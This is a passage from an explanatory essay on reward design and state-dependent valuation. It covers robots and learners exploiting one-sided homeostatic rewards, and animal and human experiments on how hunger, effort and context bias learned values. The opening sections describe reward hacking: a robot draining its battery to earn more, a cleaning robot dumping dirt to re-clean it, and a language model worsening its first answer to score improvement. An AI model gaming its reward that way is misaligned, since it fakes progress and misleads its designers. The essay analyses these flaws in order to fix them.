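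One-sided scoring can also come from measuring need only around the moment of relief. Suppose a designer checks the robot's battery when it docks and again when it leaves, and rewards the difference. This reward omits the drain between visits, so the robot earns most by running its battery down and returning as often as possible. A language model rewarded for improving on its own first answer can likewise gain by making that answer worse. To repair the robot's signal, the designer can use the reading at the end of one visit as the "before" reading for the next. The drain between visits is then subtracted from the reward, and the sum telescopes again.

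Resets between episodes also keep rewards and penalties from cancelling. Metoyer's needs return to 0.5 at the start of every episode, after the agent has received its last reward, so the agent receives no penalty for the increase. The limit of 0.75 therefore applies to each episode separately, and an agent that relieves all its needs in each of 100 episodes collects 75 points. A learner that counts only the rewards within one episode, as Metoyer's does, has no incentive to seek resets. If its return continued across resets and its actions could end an episode, it would gain by ending episodes early. The designer can prevent this by carrying needs over from one episode to the next or by penalizing the increase at each reset.

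A moving setpoint can also create a deficit that is never penalized. If a designer raises the robot's target temperature by 5 degrees and measures both the old and new states against the new target, the robot receives no penalty for the extra need and full reward for warming up. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) cites an extension of the shaping theorem to potentials that change over time. For a drive, this means measuring the old state against the old setpoint and the new state against the new one.

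One-sided scoring differs from a drive that counts only shortfalls. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) distinguishes an agent that tries to stay exactly at its setpoint from one that only tries to avoid being below it. Only the first earns reward for burning off a surplus, which gives an overfed animal a reason to get hungrier until it reaches the setpoint. But both drives depend only on the present state, so the sum of rewards still telescopes and a full cycle earns no net reward.

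Some bonuses have no natural opposite event to penalize. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes a method that converts any reward into a potential-based form. It also describes later work showing that the conversion can change the best policy. The remedy proposed there was to reduce the bonus to zero during training. The final reward is then the right one, but a learner that has spent most of its training riding in circles still has to unlearn the habit.

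### The robot that makes messes

A deficit is hardest to penalize when it arises somewhere the reward signal doesn't measure. A long-standing textbook example is a cleaning robot that earns reward for the dirt it picks up. It can clean the floor, empty its dustbag onto it and clean it again. Unlike the circling bicycle, this is a thought experiment, but the incentive is the same. If the robot earns one point per gram, it gets 10 points every time it picks up the same 10 grams of dirt.

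The usual fix is to reward the robot for having a clean floor instead of for cleaning it. Penalizing it for new dirt would also work, because it would lose 10 points for tipping out the bag and could only earn the same 10 back by cleaning up. Both fixes require the designer to know how much dirt is on the floor.

If the signal comes from the robot's own camera, the robot can tip out its dustbag behind it, turn round and clean up. If it loses no points when new dirt comes into view, it gains reward for every mess it makes out of sight and then cleans up. If it does lose points, this trick gains it nothing, but it also has no reason to look for dirt. Finding a 10-gram mess and cleaning it up then gives a total reward of −10 + 10 = 0 without discounting, and slightly less than zero with discounting, so the robot does at least as well by never entering a dirty room.

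The designer could penalize the robot only for the messes it made itself. The robot would then have a reason to find and clean the rest, but the signal would have to depend on who made each mess. A simpler solution is a sensor that covers the whole floor and that the robot can't turn away. The robot then receives a penalty for all the dirt still on the floor, including dirt it hasn't seen, so looking for dirt doesn't increase the penalty.

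## Values learned while deprived and used later

Penalizing an agent for every rise in drive removes its incentive to make itself hungry. But the agent can still misjudge an option it happened to encounter while hungry, because the values it learned then persist after the hunger ends.

The two meals from earlier are an example. The animal ate meal A, which supplies 2 units, when its shortfall was 8, and meal B, which supplies 3, when its shortfall was 3. It stored values of 28 for A and 9 for B, so it chooses A from then on, even though B gives more reward at both shortfalls.

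The animal loses 1 point from that mistake at a shortfall of 3 and 11 points at a shortfall of 8, so its bias does the most harm when it is very hungry again.

Improving meal B wouldn't help. A meal's reward can't exceed the drive present when the animal eats it, so a meal eaten only at a shortfall of 3 can never get a stored value above 9. A snack of 0.6 units gives a reward of 9.24 at a shortfall of 8, so the animal would come to prefer that snack to the best meal it could have eaten at a shortfall of 3.

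### When more experience corrects the error

Suppose the animal keeps learning, with a learning rate of 0.1, and always picks the meal with the higher stored value. If it is 3 units short before every meal, A earns 8 each time, and A's stored value falls from 28 towards 8. The value drops below 9 after 29 meals, and the animal switches to B.

If the animal is 8 units short before every meal, it never switches to B. Meal A gives exactly the reward of 28 that the animal expects, so there is no prediction error to learn from, and the animal never finds out that B would give 39. It would have to try B at random about ten times before B's stored value rose above 28.

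The bias depends on the animal eating each meal at a particular level of hunger. If it had eaten both meals equally often at shortfalls of 8 and 3, the stored values would settle around 18 for A and 24 for B, and it would choose correctly. Averaging like this only works when the same option is best at every level of need. Suppose the choice is between a 1-unit snack and a 4-unit meal, and the animal has eaten both equally often at shortfalls of 8 and 1. The snack averages 8 and the meal averages 20, so the animal always takes the meal, even at a shortfall of 1, where the meal earns −8 because it takes the animal far past its setpoint.

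### Starlings, locusts and fish

Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik (2004), in *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, tested for this bias in 12 wild-caught starlings. The birds learned to peck two keys of different colours for food, one in sessions when they were hungry and the other in sessions after the researchers had fed them. Both keys gave the same number of identical rewards. When the birds later had to choose between the keys, they significantly preferred the one they had used while hungrier.

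This preference does no harm when the rewards are equal, so Pompilio and Kacelnik (2005), in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, made starlings wait longer for the preferred option in some treatments. The option the birds met after feeding always delivered food after 10 seconds. The option they met while hungry took 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds, depending on the treatment. At equal delays the birds strongly preferred the option they had met while hungry. The preference weakened as that option's delay grew, and at 17.5 seconds they were indifferent.

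Even indifference made the birds wait longer than necessary. A bird that splits its choices equally between delays of 10 and 17.5 seconds waits 13.75 seconds on average, when it could wait 10 every time. If the value of food is inversely proportional to the delay, meeting an option while hungry raised its value by 75 percent.

Pompilio and Kacelnik found that the starlings remembered the delays correctly, so the birds preferred an option they knew took longer.

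Researchers have found the effect in insects and fish as well as birds. Pompilio, Kacelnik and Behmer (2006), in *State-dependent learned valuation drives choice in an invertebrate*, found it in the desert locust, a species of grasshopper. In 2009, Aw and colleagues trained 11 banded tetras, a species of fish, on two food options in a Y-shaped maze. They blocked one arm on each training trial, so that the fish met one option while hungry and the other while nearly full. Training took about 65 trials on average. In 24 free choices, the fish favoured the option they had met while hungry, whether or not they were hungry at the time.

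Kacelnik and colleagues call this pattern *state-dependent valuation learning*. They report a similar preference for options that had cost the animal more effort.

### Did the animals ignore their present hunger?

In these experiments, hunger at the time of choice did not affect which option the animals preferred. Kacelnik and colleagues conclude that animals form preferences while learning, not while choosing.

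However, both options supplied food, so multiplying each stored value by a starling's current hunger would not change which value was higher. The experiments show that hunger during learning biased what the animals stored, but they do not show whether the animals also took their present hunger into account. Testing that requires options that serve different needs, such as food and salt.

Hunger can also affect how closely an animal follows its preferences. Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, had six marmosets choose between pairs of five familiar foods when they were hungry, sated or in between. Their rankings of the foods did not differ significantly between the three states. But about 15 percent of the possible triples of choices were inconsistent when the monkeys were sated, compared with about 5 percent when they were hungry. A triple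 was inconsistent if, for example, a monkey preferred apple to bread, bread to banana and banana to apple.

Hunger during learning can bias stored values in at least two ways. The animal might store the reward itself, as in the meal example, and the preference would then last no matter how long training continued. Or it might store the size of the outcome but learn it faster when hungry, as van Swieten and Bogacz propose.

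With the needs from their simple model and a learning rate of 0.1, a hungry learner closes 40 percent of the gap between its estimate and the reward's true size on every trial, while a nearly full learner closes 0.4 percent. After 65 trials from a starting estimate of zero, the hungry learner's estimate is almost exact, but the nearly full learner's is only 23 percent of the true size. It would need about 575 trials to reach 90 percent. Very long training could therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

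van Swieten and Bogacz also simulated the fish experiment with a fuller model of the basal ganglia, a set of brain regions that helps select actions. In this model, "Go" neurons promote an action and "Nogo" neurons hold it back. Dopamine strengthens the first and weakens the second:

output for an action = D × G − (1 − D) × N, where D = m/(1 + m)

G and N are the learned strengths of the Go and Nogo pathways, m is the current need, and D is the dopamine level that this need produces. When the need is 2, D is two thirds, so Go counts twice as much as Nogo. Dividing the output by 1 − D gives mG − N, which is the need times the benefit, minus the drawback.

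In the simulations, training while hungry produced larger Go strengths, and the fish preferred the option they had learned while hungry, whether or not they were hungry when choosing. This bias arose because they had met each option at only one level of need.

### Could the bias be useful?

Pompilio and colleagues suggest that the mechanism behind this preference is probably a sound solution to a common problem of choice, even though evolution might be expected to remove a preference that leaves an animal with less food. They base this on its presence in locusts, which are only distantly related to birds and mammals and have very different nervous systems. Another possible explanation is that learning by storing one number per option takes few resources, so many species might do it even if the resulting bias brings no benefit.

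In 2012, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston made a more formal case for the bias. They argued that natural selection can favour letting hunger affect what an animal learns for future decisions when the environment changes and the animal is uncertain about its present conditions.

Extending the meal example shows how this could work. Suppose the animal is 8 units short at half of its meals, which fall in lean periods, and 3 units short at the other half, which fall in good periods. It met A in a lean period, so it knows that A is available then. It met B in a good period, and B might disappear when food is scarce. If B is never available in lean periods, the animal earns an average of 18 per meal by always going to A and 4.5 by always going to B. Always choosing A remains better unless B is available in at least 69 percent of lean periods. In this case, A's higher stored value leads the animal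 to the source it can rely on when it needs food most.

This defence assumes that an animal's hunger during learning is evidence of the conditions in which it will need the food again. In the laboratory, the experimenter decides when a starling is hungry, so its hunger isn't evidence of later conditions. The same is true of a robot whose battery happened to be low when it first found a dock. The defence also assumes that the animal can't easily track the conditions directly. An animal that stored separate values for lean and good periods would do better than one that always chose A.

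Even where these assumptions hold, the argument shows only that selection could favour the bias, not that starlings or locusts evolved it for this reason.

### Dopamine after a change of need

If animals stored only one value for each cue, a change in need would affect their response to a cue only after they had tried the reward again. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) measured dopamine release in eight rats that worked for either food pellets or sugar solution. Before some sessions, the rats had an hour of free access to one reward, and they then chose the other more often.

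On the first trials after such a meal, the rats' dopamine response to the cues fell by a similar amount for both rewards. A few seconds later, after the lever had come out but before any reward arrived, dopamine was lower if the lever led to the reward the rats had just eaten. The responses to the cues also came to differ between the two rewards within the first fifth of the session, as the rats experienced the rewards in their new state.

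The dopamine response adjusted faster when hunger returned. In the next ordinary session, the first cue for the previously unwanted reward produced about as much dopamine as it had before the free meal. A learner that stored only one value for that cue would have started the session with the lowered value and had to relearn the old one. Papageorgiou and colleagues infer that the dopamine system can draw on stored values when an animal returns to a familiar state.

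Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, also found that rats' dopamine response to a food cue fell quickly after they were fed, without another pairing of the cue and the food. The response fell whether the rats had eaten that food or a different one.

*Reward Bases* offers an explanation for such rapid changes. Its learner keeps a separate value for each type of reward and multiplies it by the current need, so a change in need takes effect at once. The model reproduces the difference in dopamine after the first lever came out, but it doesn't obviously explain why the response to the first cue would fall equally for both rewards. However, the experiment used only eight rats and could easily have missed a small difference between the cues.

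### The salt experiment

The change is greater when an outcome switches from harmful to useful. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the taste of salt lowered the activity of dopamine neurons below normal in rats that had enough sodium. After sodium depletion, the same taste raised their activity even higher than sugar had. This shows that the value of *tasting* salt depends on present need, but not whether a cue for salt changes in value before the animal tastes salt again.

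Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with 12 rats. Levers came out of the walls of a chamber, each with a distinctive sound. After one lever appeared, the rats received a squirt in the mouth of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. After another they received a sugar solution, and after a third they received nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

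After at least 50 pairings of lever and taste, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a shortage of sodium, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any solution. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other levers did not change.

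The rats had found this salt disgusting every time they had tasted it. They did not taste it again until later that day, when they mostly made licking movements like those they made to sugar. Several days later, after their sodium had recovered, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the test.

A learner that stores only past rewards can't adjust a lever's value to a new salt deficit until it tastes the salt again. Suppose 2 units of salt give a reward of −4 at the setpoint and 28 at a shortfall of 8 units, and the learner has stored −4 for the lever. When the shortfall arises, the stored value is still −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, it rises to −0.8 after one taste and to 2.08 after two, so the learner would avoid the lever until it had tasted the salt twice.

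In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) call such a learner *model-free* because it stores how good things were but not what they were. They argue that the rats must have used a *model-based* process, which predicts the outcome and then values it. The rats remembered that the lever meant salt and worked out the value of salt in their new state.

Salt may be a special case. A shortage of sodium can be fatal, so rats may have an innate circuit that makes salt attractive whenever they lack it. The experiment therefore shows that revaluation without new experience is possible, but not that animals can do it for every need.

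### How need changes a cue's attraction

Robinson and Berridge explain the result with the theory of *incentive salience*, the quality that makes a reward or its cue attractive and worth pursuing. Berridge traces the idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed that cues take on some of the attraction of the rewards they predict. Toates added that this attraction depends on the animal's current state, so a food cue is more attractive to a hungry animal.

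Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this into a formula. The version for salt adds the effect of the present state to the learned value:

attraction of the cue = learned value + log κ

Here κ (kappa) represents the change in the animal's state since learning. It is 1 if nothing has changed and above 1 if the need has grown. With a learned value of −1, the cue's attraction is −1 when κ is 1 and about +0.1 when κ is 3. Multiplying the learned value by a κ of 3 would instead give −3, making the salt lever even more repulsive to a rat that needed salt.

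The formula describes the reversal, but much of the explanation depends on κ. Responses to the sugar lever and to the lever that predicted nothing didn't change, so the sodium shortage must affect only cues for salt. This requires a record of which cue predicts which outcome. Van Swieten and Bogacz also object that the model doesn't explain how the animal learns the original value.

They also point to a conflict with the dopamine experiment by Cone and colleagues. Rats that had learned about a salt cue while in sodium balance showed almost no dopamine response to it, even when they were later short of sodium, whereas the formula predicts a stronger response in that state. The result is also hard to reconcile with the sudden attraction that Robinson and Berridge observed. The results may differ because Robinson and Berridge's much saltier solution had taught their rats more about the cue,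 since those rats had clearly learned to avoid it.

### Why animals don't always revalue

Rats sometimes fail to adjust as sensibly. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* contrasts the salt result with work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the researchers later made them thirsty instead, the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty did favour the lever.

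Dayan and Berridge suggest that the results differ because the two tasks involve different kinds of learning. In the salt experiment, the lever predicted salt whatever the rats did, and the value of such a cue can change as soon as the animal's state changes. When an animal has to choose an action to obtain an outcome, it may rely on its memory of how good that outcome was, so it may need to experience the outcome again in the new state.

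*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* instead emphasizes time and distraction. Salt arrived as soon as the lever went back into the wall, whereas rats that worked for sugar water had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. On this view, the brain's fixed responses to hunger, thirst and lack of salt act mainly on predictions about what is about to happen, and the brain judges more distant outcomes by values it learned in the past.

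An early result from Balleine supports this. Some rats learned to press a lever for food while hungry. When tested after eating their fill, they still pressed it often but seldom opened the flap to get the food. The rats had learned both actions to get food, so the difference between predictive cues and chosen actions can't fully explain the result. The smell of food behind the flap might explain it, but according to the essay, a later experiment confirmed that experience in the new state mattered more for distant outcomes than for immediate ones.

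The same distinction might explain why the starlings kept their bias. Their food came at least 10 seconds after a peck, which may have been long enough for stored values to dominate the choice. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments compared immediate and delayed food in starlings that had learned at different levels of hunger.

### Two repairs

A designer can prevent an artificial learner from carrying values across states by including the learner's current need in its description of the state. The learner then stores separate values for meal A at a shortfall of 8 and at a shortfall of 3. Alternatively, it can store what each meal supplies and recompute the reward from its current need whenever it chooses a meal.

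Suppose each learner has eaten A only at a shortfall of 8 and B only at a shortfall of 3, and that values start at zero. They would make the following choices:

| Shortfall at choice | Reward from A | Reward from B | One value per meal | Need added to the state | Reward recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 39 | A | A | B |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | A | B | B |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | A | No preference | A |

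Adding the need to the state stops the false comparison of 28 with 9. But the learner still doesn't know the value of B at a shortfall of 8, or of either meal at a shortfall of 1. It has to try each option in each state, and will then choose correctly in all three. Until then, it chooses A at a shortfall of 8 because, as before, it hasn't learned that B is better there.

Learning a separate value for each level of need can take a long time. van Swieten and Bogacz compared their basal ganglia model with a Q-learner that divided the range of possible needs into either 4 or 10 levels. Both learned to estimate value well, but the Q-learner took significantly more trials, and it was slower with 10 levels than with 4. Fewer levels make each value less precise. In their test, the true value varied by up to 0.5 within each of the 4 levels and by up to 0.2 within each of the 10. With three needs and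 10 levels for each, a learner would have to store 1,000 values for every option.

A neural network that receives the need as an input can apply what it learns at one level of need to similar levels. The four-legged robots that learned to balance two nutrients used this kind of network. But the network's estimate of an option's value can still be wrong at levels of need where it has never tried that option.

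Recomputing the reward avoids this problem because the learner can calculate a meal's reward for any shortfall. It knows that A supplies 2 units and B supplies 3, so it can work out that B is better when the shortfall is above 2.5 and A is better when it is below 2.5. To do this, the learner needs to know its drive function, its current need and the size of each outcome. If hunger has biased its estimate of an outcome's size, as in van Swieten and Bogacz's simple model, the recomputed reward will be biased too.

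*Reward Bases* achieves the same result more simply, because its learner only multiplies stored amounts by current needs. In a simulated room with three kinds of object, the learner adapted to changes in which object was valuable about as well as a *successor representation*, which learns how often the agent will visit every future state, but used much less memory. Like any rule that multiplies amount by need, though, it can choose wrongly close to the setpoint. For example, at a shortfall of 1 it would choose meal B over meal A.

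A learner that recomputes rewards should also base them on the need it will have when the outcome arrives. An animal that is 1 unit short should prefer a 1-unit snack to a 4-unit meal if both are within reach. If both are seven hours away and its shortfall grows by 1 unit an hour, it will be 8 units short on arrival, and the meal will earn a reward of 48 and the snack 15.

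## Outcomes judged against what came before them

Food does a hungry starling more good than a full one, so a hungry starling has some reason to value it more. But even when its bodily needs are the same, a learner can value an outcome more if it scores that outcome against a worse reference point. The reference point might be how things were a moment earlier or what else the learner usually gets in the same place.

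### Twenty pecks or one

In *"Work ethic" in pigeons* (2000), Clement, Feltus and colleagues trained eight pigeons to peck a white circle. On half of the trials, a single peck replaced the circle with two coloured keys, such as red and yellow. On the other half, the bird had to peck 20 times, and the keys were green and blue. In each pair, one colour led to food and the other to nothing. The food was the same whether the bird had pecked once or 20 times, and it came six seconds after the bird chose a key.

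The researchers then offered the two food colours side by side. The pigeons preferred the colour that had followed 20 pecks, choosing it 69 percent of the time. When offered the two unrewarded colours, they chose the one that had been paired with it 84 percent of the time. Clement and colleagues suggest that some of a food colour's value transfers to the colour beside it.

The birds made some of these test choices after one peck, some after 20 and some after none, and the number of pecks made no significant difference. The preference therefore seems to have come from training rather than from the work the bird had just done. Most learning theories, including Hull's, predict no preference, because they base a signal's value on what follows it.

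Clement and colleagues proposed that a reward gains value from the unpleasantness of what came just before it, an explanation now called *within-trial contrast*. In Zentall's (2010) account, in *Justification of Effort by Humans and Pigeons*, each trial starts at a value of zero. Work pushes the value below zero, and 20 pecks push it lower than one peck does. The signal for food then raises it to the same positive level in both cases, and the animal values the signal by the size of the rise.

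Suppose one peck lowers the value to −1, 20 pecks lower it to −8, and the signal for food raises it to 10. The rise is 11 after one peck and 18 after 20, so the bird prefers the colour that follows 20 pecks, although both colours leave it equally well off.

Over a whole trial, the losses and gains add up to 10 either way, so a bird that counted both would have no reason to seek out extra work. But the loss comes before the colour appears, and a learner that credits each signal only with what follows it never subtracts the loss from that colour's value. Penalizing every rise in drive therefore does not remove this distortion.

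Zentall describes another experiment that fits this pattern, in which pigeons had to peck 30 times for food from one feeder and once for the same food from another. During training, their preference for the first feeder rose by 20.5 percent relative to a control condition. Zentall stresses that the birds had come to like the place where food followed the harder work, not the work itself.

### Mouse clicks and embarrassment

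Klein, Bhatt and Zentall ran a version with people in 2005. Participants clicked a blue square either once or 20 to 30 times to bring up a pair of abstract shapes, one of which was correct. When they later chose between the two correct shapes, 65.2 percent of their choices were for the one that had taken more clicks. Zentall reports similar results from adults who had to press harder on a sensor (64.2 percent) and from children who had to wait six seconds before a task that earned them a cartoon clip (62.3 percent).

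Psychologists have usually explained such preferences by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and behaviour don't match. In a 1959 study, students read a passage aloud and then judged how interesting a discussion group was. Those whose passage contained embarrassing material rated the group as more interesting. On the dissonance account, they needed to believe that the group had been worth the embarrassment.

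Zentall thinks contrast is a simpler explanation because it also applies to pigeons, which are unlikely to need to justify their behaviour to themselves. This argument depends on how strong the evidence from pigeons is.

Timing could also explain the preference. Twenty pecks take longer than one, so the colour that follows them appears after a larger share of the wait for food has passed. If one peck takes 1 second, 20 pecks take 10, and food always comes 6 seconds after the last peck, the colour appears 14 percent of the way through the wait after one peck and 63 percent after 20. An animal that values a signal by how much of the wait has passed would prefer the second colour even if it didn't find the pecks unpleasant. Zentall replies that when his group made the two kinds of trial equally long, pigeons still preferred the colour that followed the less-liked event.

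### A disputed effect

Other laboratories have struggled to reproduce the original result. In 2007, Vasconcelos, Urcuioli and Lionello-DeNolf reported five experiments closely modelled on the original one. The pigeons' preference between the two food colours did not differ significantly from chance in any of them.

Arantes and Grace reported a different pattern in 2008. Their pigeons chose the colours from the 20-peck trials 75 percent of the time when the test choice followed a single peck, but only 34 percent of the time when it followed 20 pecks. The birds seemed to favour whichever colours they didn't usually see after that amount of work. If extra work had simply raised a colour's stored value, the preference should have been the same in both cases, as it was in Clement and colleagues' study.

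Zentall's main reply is that the effect often needs longer training than these birds received. He adds that some of Arantes and Grace's pigeons got extended training but had previously been in experiments where food was scarce, so 20 pecks may not have bothered them much.

*Extensive Training is Insufficient to Produce the Work-Ethic Effect in Pigeons* (Vasconcelos and Urcuioli, 2009) tested the first reply. Pigeons that had learned the colours received at least 60 extra sessions, three times as many as in the original study. One experiment used the original procedure, and the other used a procedure similar to one that had worked with starlings. Neither produced a significant preference for the colours that followed more work. The first reply is also hard to reconcile with the original study, which found a clear preference after only 20 extra sessions.

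*Understanding preference shifts* (Meindl, 2012) reviews how the procedures of the successful and unsuccessful studies differed, and finds limitations in both main explanations, contrast and state-dependent valuation. It proposes a third, based on "motivating operations", behaviour analysts' term for events that temporarily change how well something works as a reward. A later review, *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, still includes the preference for rewards that took more effort to get among the biases that pigeons share with people.

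These experiments used few birds, so their failure to find the effect doesn't rule out a small one. They do show that the effect is unreliable in pigeons, at least when the unpleasant event is extra pecking. That weakens Zentall's case for explaining human dissonance as a contrast effect, because the case depends on a reliable effect in an animal that has no need to justify its effort.

### Unpleasantness or energy?

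State-dependent valuation learning, which Kacelnik's group uses to explain the effects of hunger, could also explain the effects of effort. Work uses energy, and the larger shortfall makes food more rewarding. With the squared drive from earlier sections, a 2-unit meal gives a reward of 8 at a shortfall of 3. If the animal first spends 1 unit of energy on a flight, its shortfall is 4 and the same meal gives a reward of 12.

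Under the contrast account, any unpleasant event raises the value of what follows, whereas under the energy account, only events that use enough energy do. If 20 pecks use a hundredth of a unit of energy, the reward for the meal rises from 8 to just 8.04, a difference that might never show up in a bird's choices.

Aw, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik tested the competing accounts in 2011, in three experiments with starlings that Kacelnik and colleagues summarize. In two of them, the birds had to wait longer before one option than before the other. In the third, they had to make a different number of flights before each of three options. The birds were then tested by letting them choose among the options without waiting or flying.

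The starlings had no preference between options that had followed different waits, but they preferred options that had followed more flights. The strength of these preferences was also consistent across the three options, because their preference for the option that had followed the most flights over the one that had followed the fewest was at least as strong as their preference between either of these and the middle option.

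The energy account predicts this, and Aw and colleagues suggest it may explain why studies of contrast have had unreliable results. A defender of contrast could reply that the starlings may not have minded the waits. Pigeons in Zentall's laboratory preferred a colour that had followed a six-second delay, choosing it about two thirds of the time, but only when the delay was signalled at the start of the trial. An experiment that used waits would need separate evidence that the animals found them unpleasant.

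The energy account does not easily explain the results in humans. Thirty mouse clicks use almost no energy, and the participants weren't working for food. If the human results are sound, something other than energy must produce them, such as contrast or dissonance.

### Equal delays, unequal values

A reference point can also come from the other options an animal meets in the same setting. *Context-dependent utility overrides absolute memory as a determinant of choice* (Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2010) demonstrated this with starlings and four keys. In one setting, one key delivered food after 5 seconds and another after 10. In a second setting, a different key delivered food after 10 seconds and another after 20. The keys appeared one at a time during training, so the birds never chose between them.

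The researchers then offered the two 10-second keys together. The starlings preferred the one whose alternative had taken 20 seconds.

In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013) repeated the test and adjusted the pauses between trials so that food arrived at the same rate in both settings. The birds were therefore unlikely to be hungrier in one setting than in the other. The seven birds that completed the experiment chose the 10-second key from the slower setting 69.7 percent of the time on average, and every bird chose it more than half the time.

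The birds seem to have known that the two 10-second keys had equal delays and still valued them differently. To check whether the birds remembered one as faster, Vasconcelos and colleagues included trials in which a key stayed lit for a minute and no food came. A starling that expects food after 10 seconds pecks fastest at around 10 seconds. The birds' pecking peaked near the right time for every key and did not differ systematically between the two 10-second keys.

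The length of the delay also affected the starlings' choices. When they had to choose between the 5-second key and the 10-second key from the slower setting, each of which had been the better option where they learned about it, they chose the 5-second key about 80 percent of the time. Birds that remembered only how each key ranked in its own setting would have had no preference.

Pompilio and Kacelnik also found that the better ranking could make up for about four seconds of extra delay. They trained birds with delays of 14 and 28 seconds in the slower setting, then offered the 14-second key against the 10-second key from the faster one. Kacelnik and colleagues report that the birds were indifferent, although they preferred the 10-second key when they had met both keys in a single setting.

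Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to predict their birds' choices from how quickly the birds pecked each key when it appeared alone in the same sessions. A simulation drew one of these response times at random for each key and chose the key with the shorter time. It predicted that the birds would choose the 10-second key from the slower setting 70.3 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as they did. It was less accurate for the choice between the 5-second and 10-second keys, where it predicted 62 percent for the 5-second key and the birds actually chose it 80 percent of the time.

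Bees may remember less about their options than starlings do. *Bumblebees retrieve only the ordinal ranking of foraging options* reports that when bees compared options they had met in different settings, they remembered only how each had ranked in its own setting.

A preference that depends on context doesn't prove that an animal experiences outcomes as gains and losses. *Gains v. losses, or context dependence generated by confusion?* (Houston and Wiesner, 2020) re-examined a starling experiment that had seemed to show such experiences, and found that a model of choice with occasional memory errors could account for the data. The pecking test makes it unlikely that distorted memories of delay explain the preference between the 10-second keys, but it is not direct evidence of how the birds felt.

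### When avoiding a loss counts as a win

People also seem to judge monetary outcomes by their context. In *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015), 28 people chose between symbols that always appeared in the same pairs. In a winning pair, one symbol paid 50 cents three quarters of the time and the other a quarter of the time. In a losing pair, one symbol cost 50 cents a quarter of the time and the other three quarters of the time. Otherwise, people neither won nor lost money.

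Losing pairs are a problem for ordinary Q-learning. Someone who avoids a loss receives zero, and if the stored value is also zero, there is no prediction error to strengthen the choice. Yet people learned to avoid losses just as well as they learned to win.

Palminteri and colleagues explain this with a learner that also estimates V, the average outcome of the pair, and subtracts it from each outcome before learning:

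new Q = Q + α × [ (R − V) − Q ]

new V = V + αᵥ × [ average outcome on this trial − V ]

Q is the stored value of a symbol, R is the outcome in money, and α and αᵥ are learning rates. If the person sees what both symbols would have paid, the average outcome on a trial is the mean of the two.

In a losing pair, the baseline V settles at −25 cents, so avoiding a loss counts as 0 − (−25), or +25 cents. With a learning rate of 0.1, that outcome raises a stored value of zero to 2.5 cents, whereas an ordinary Q-learner would leave it at zero. In a winning pair, V settles at +25 cents, so a win counts as +25 cents and getting nothing counts as −25 cents.

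If learning continues until the averages settle, the four symbols have these values in cents:

| Symbol | True average | Value after subtracting V |
|---|---|---|
| Wins 75% of the time | +37.5 | +12.5 |
| Wins 25% of the time | +12.5 | −12.5 |
| Loses 25% of the time | −12.5 | +12.5 |
| Loses 75% of the time | −37.5 | −12.5 |

Within each pair, the better symbol still has the higher value, so the learner chooses correctly. But the rule reverses the order of the two middle symbols. A learner choosing between them would take the one that loses money on average, and each such choice would cost it 25 cents.

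Palminteri and colleagues tested for this by recombining the symbols after training. Participants preferred the symbol that sometimes lost to the one that sometimes won. This reversal appeared for symbols whose training had shown the outcomes of both options, which makes a pair's average easier to learn. The test gave no feedback and paid no money, although the researchers asked participants to choose as if they were playing for money.

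The table exaggerates the effect. It gives the same value to the symbol that usually wins and the one that seldom loses, but people preferred the one that usually wins. The model fitted to people's choices gave the two middle symbols values of about −5 and +5 cents instead of −12.5 and +12.5.

Brain scans were consistent with this. When people could see both outcomes, avoiding a loss activated the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that usually responds to rewards.

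### Ten cents that look like a euro

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, added a difference in stakes. In some pairs, 60 participants could win or lose 1 euro, and in others only 10 cents. The researchers proposed that people adjust for the size of the stakes as well as for whether a pair wins or loses:

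relative reward = outcome ÷ stake, plus 1 if the pair can only lose

By this rule, winning a euro, winning 10 cents and avoiding a loss of either size all count as 1. Losing, or failing to win, counts as 0. The model that best fitted people's choices mixes this score with the actual amount of money:

reward = ω × relative reward + (1 − ω) × outcome

The weight ω runs from 0, for a person who learns only from the money, to 1, for a person who learns only from the relative score.

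Suppose one symbol wins 10 cents three quarters of the time and another wins a euro a quarter of the time. They pay 7.5 cents and 25 cents on average, but their average relative rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. With ω at 0.5, their stored values are about 0.41 and 0.25, so the learner prefers the first symbol even though it pays less on average. This happens whenever ω exceeds about 0.26.

Participants made this mistake when Bavard and colleagues recombined the symbols. Averaged over all pairings, they chose the 10-cent symbol 71 percent of the time and the euro symbol 41 percent of the time. They also preferred the 10-cent symbol when the two were paired directly. And they tended to prefer a symbol that occasionally lost 10 cents to one that occasionally won 10 cents.

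Relative valuation grew stronger as people learned, and it was stronger when they saw more of the outcomes. People who better understood how the task paired the symbols also tended to learn more about each symbol's place within its pair, so the mistakes were not a sign of confusion about which symbols belonged together.

### What relative scoring buys

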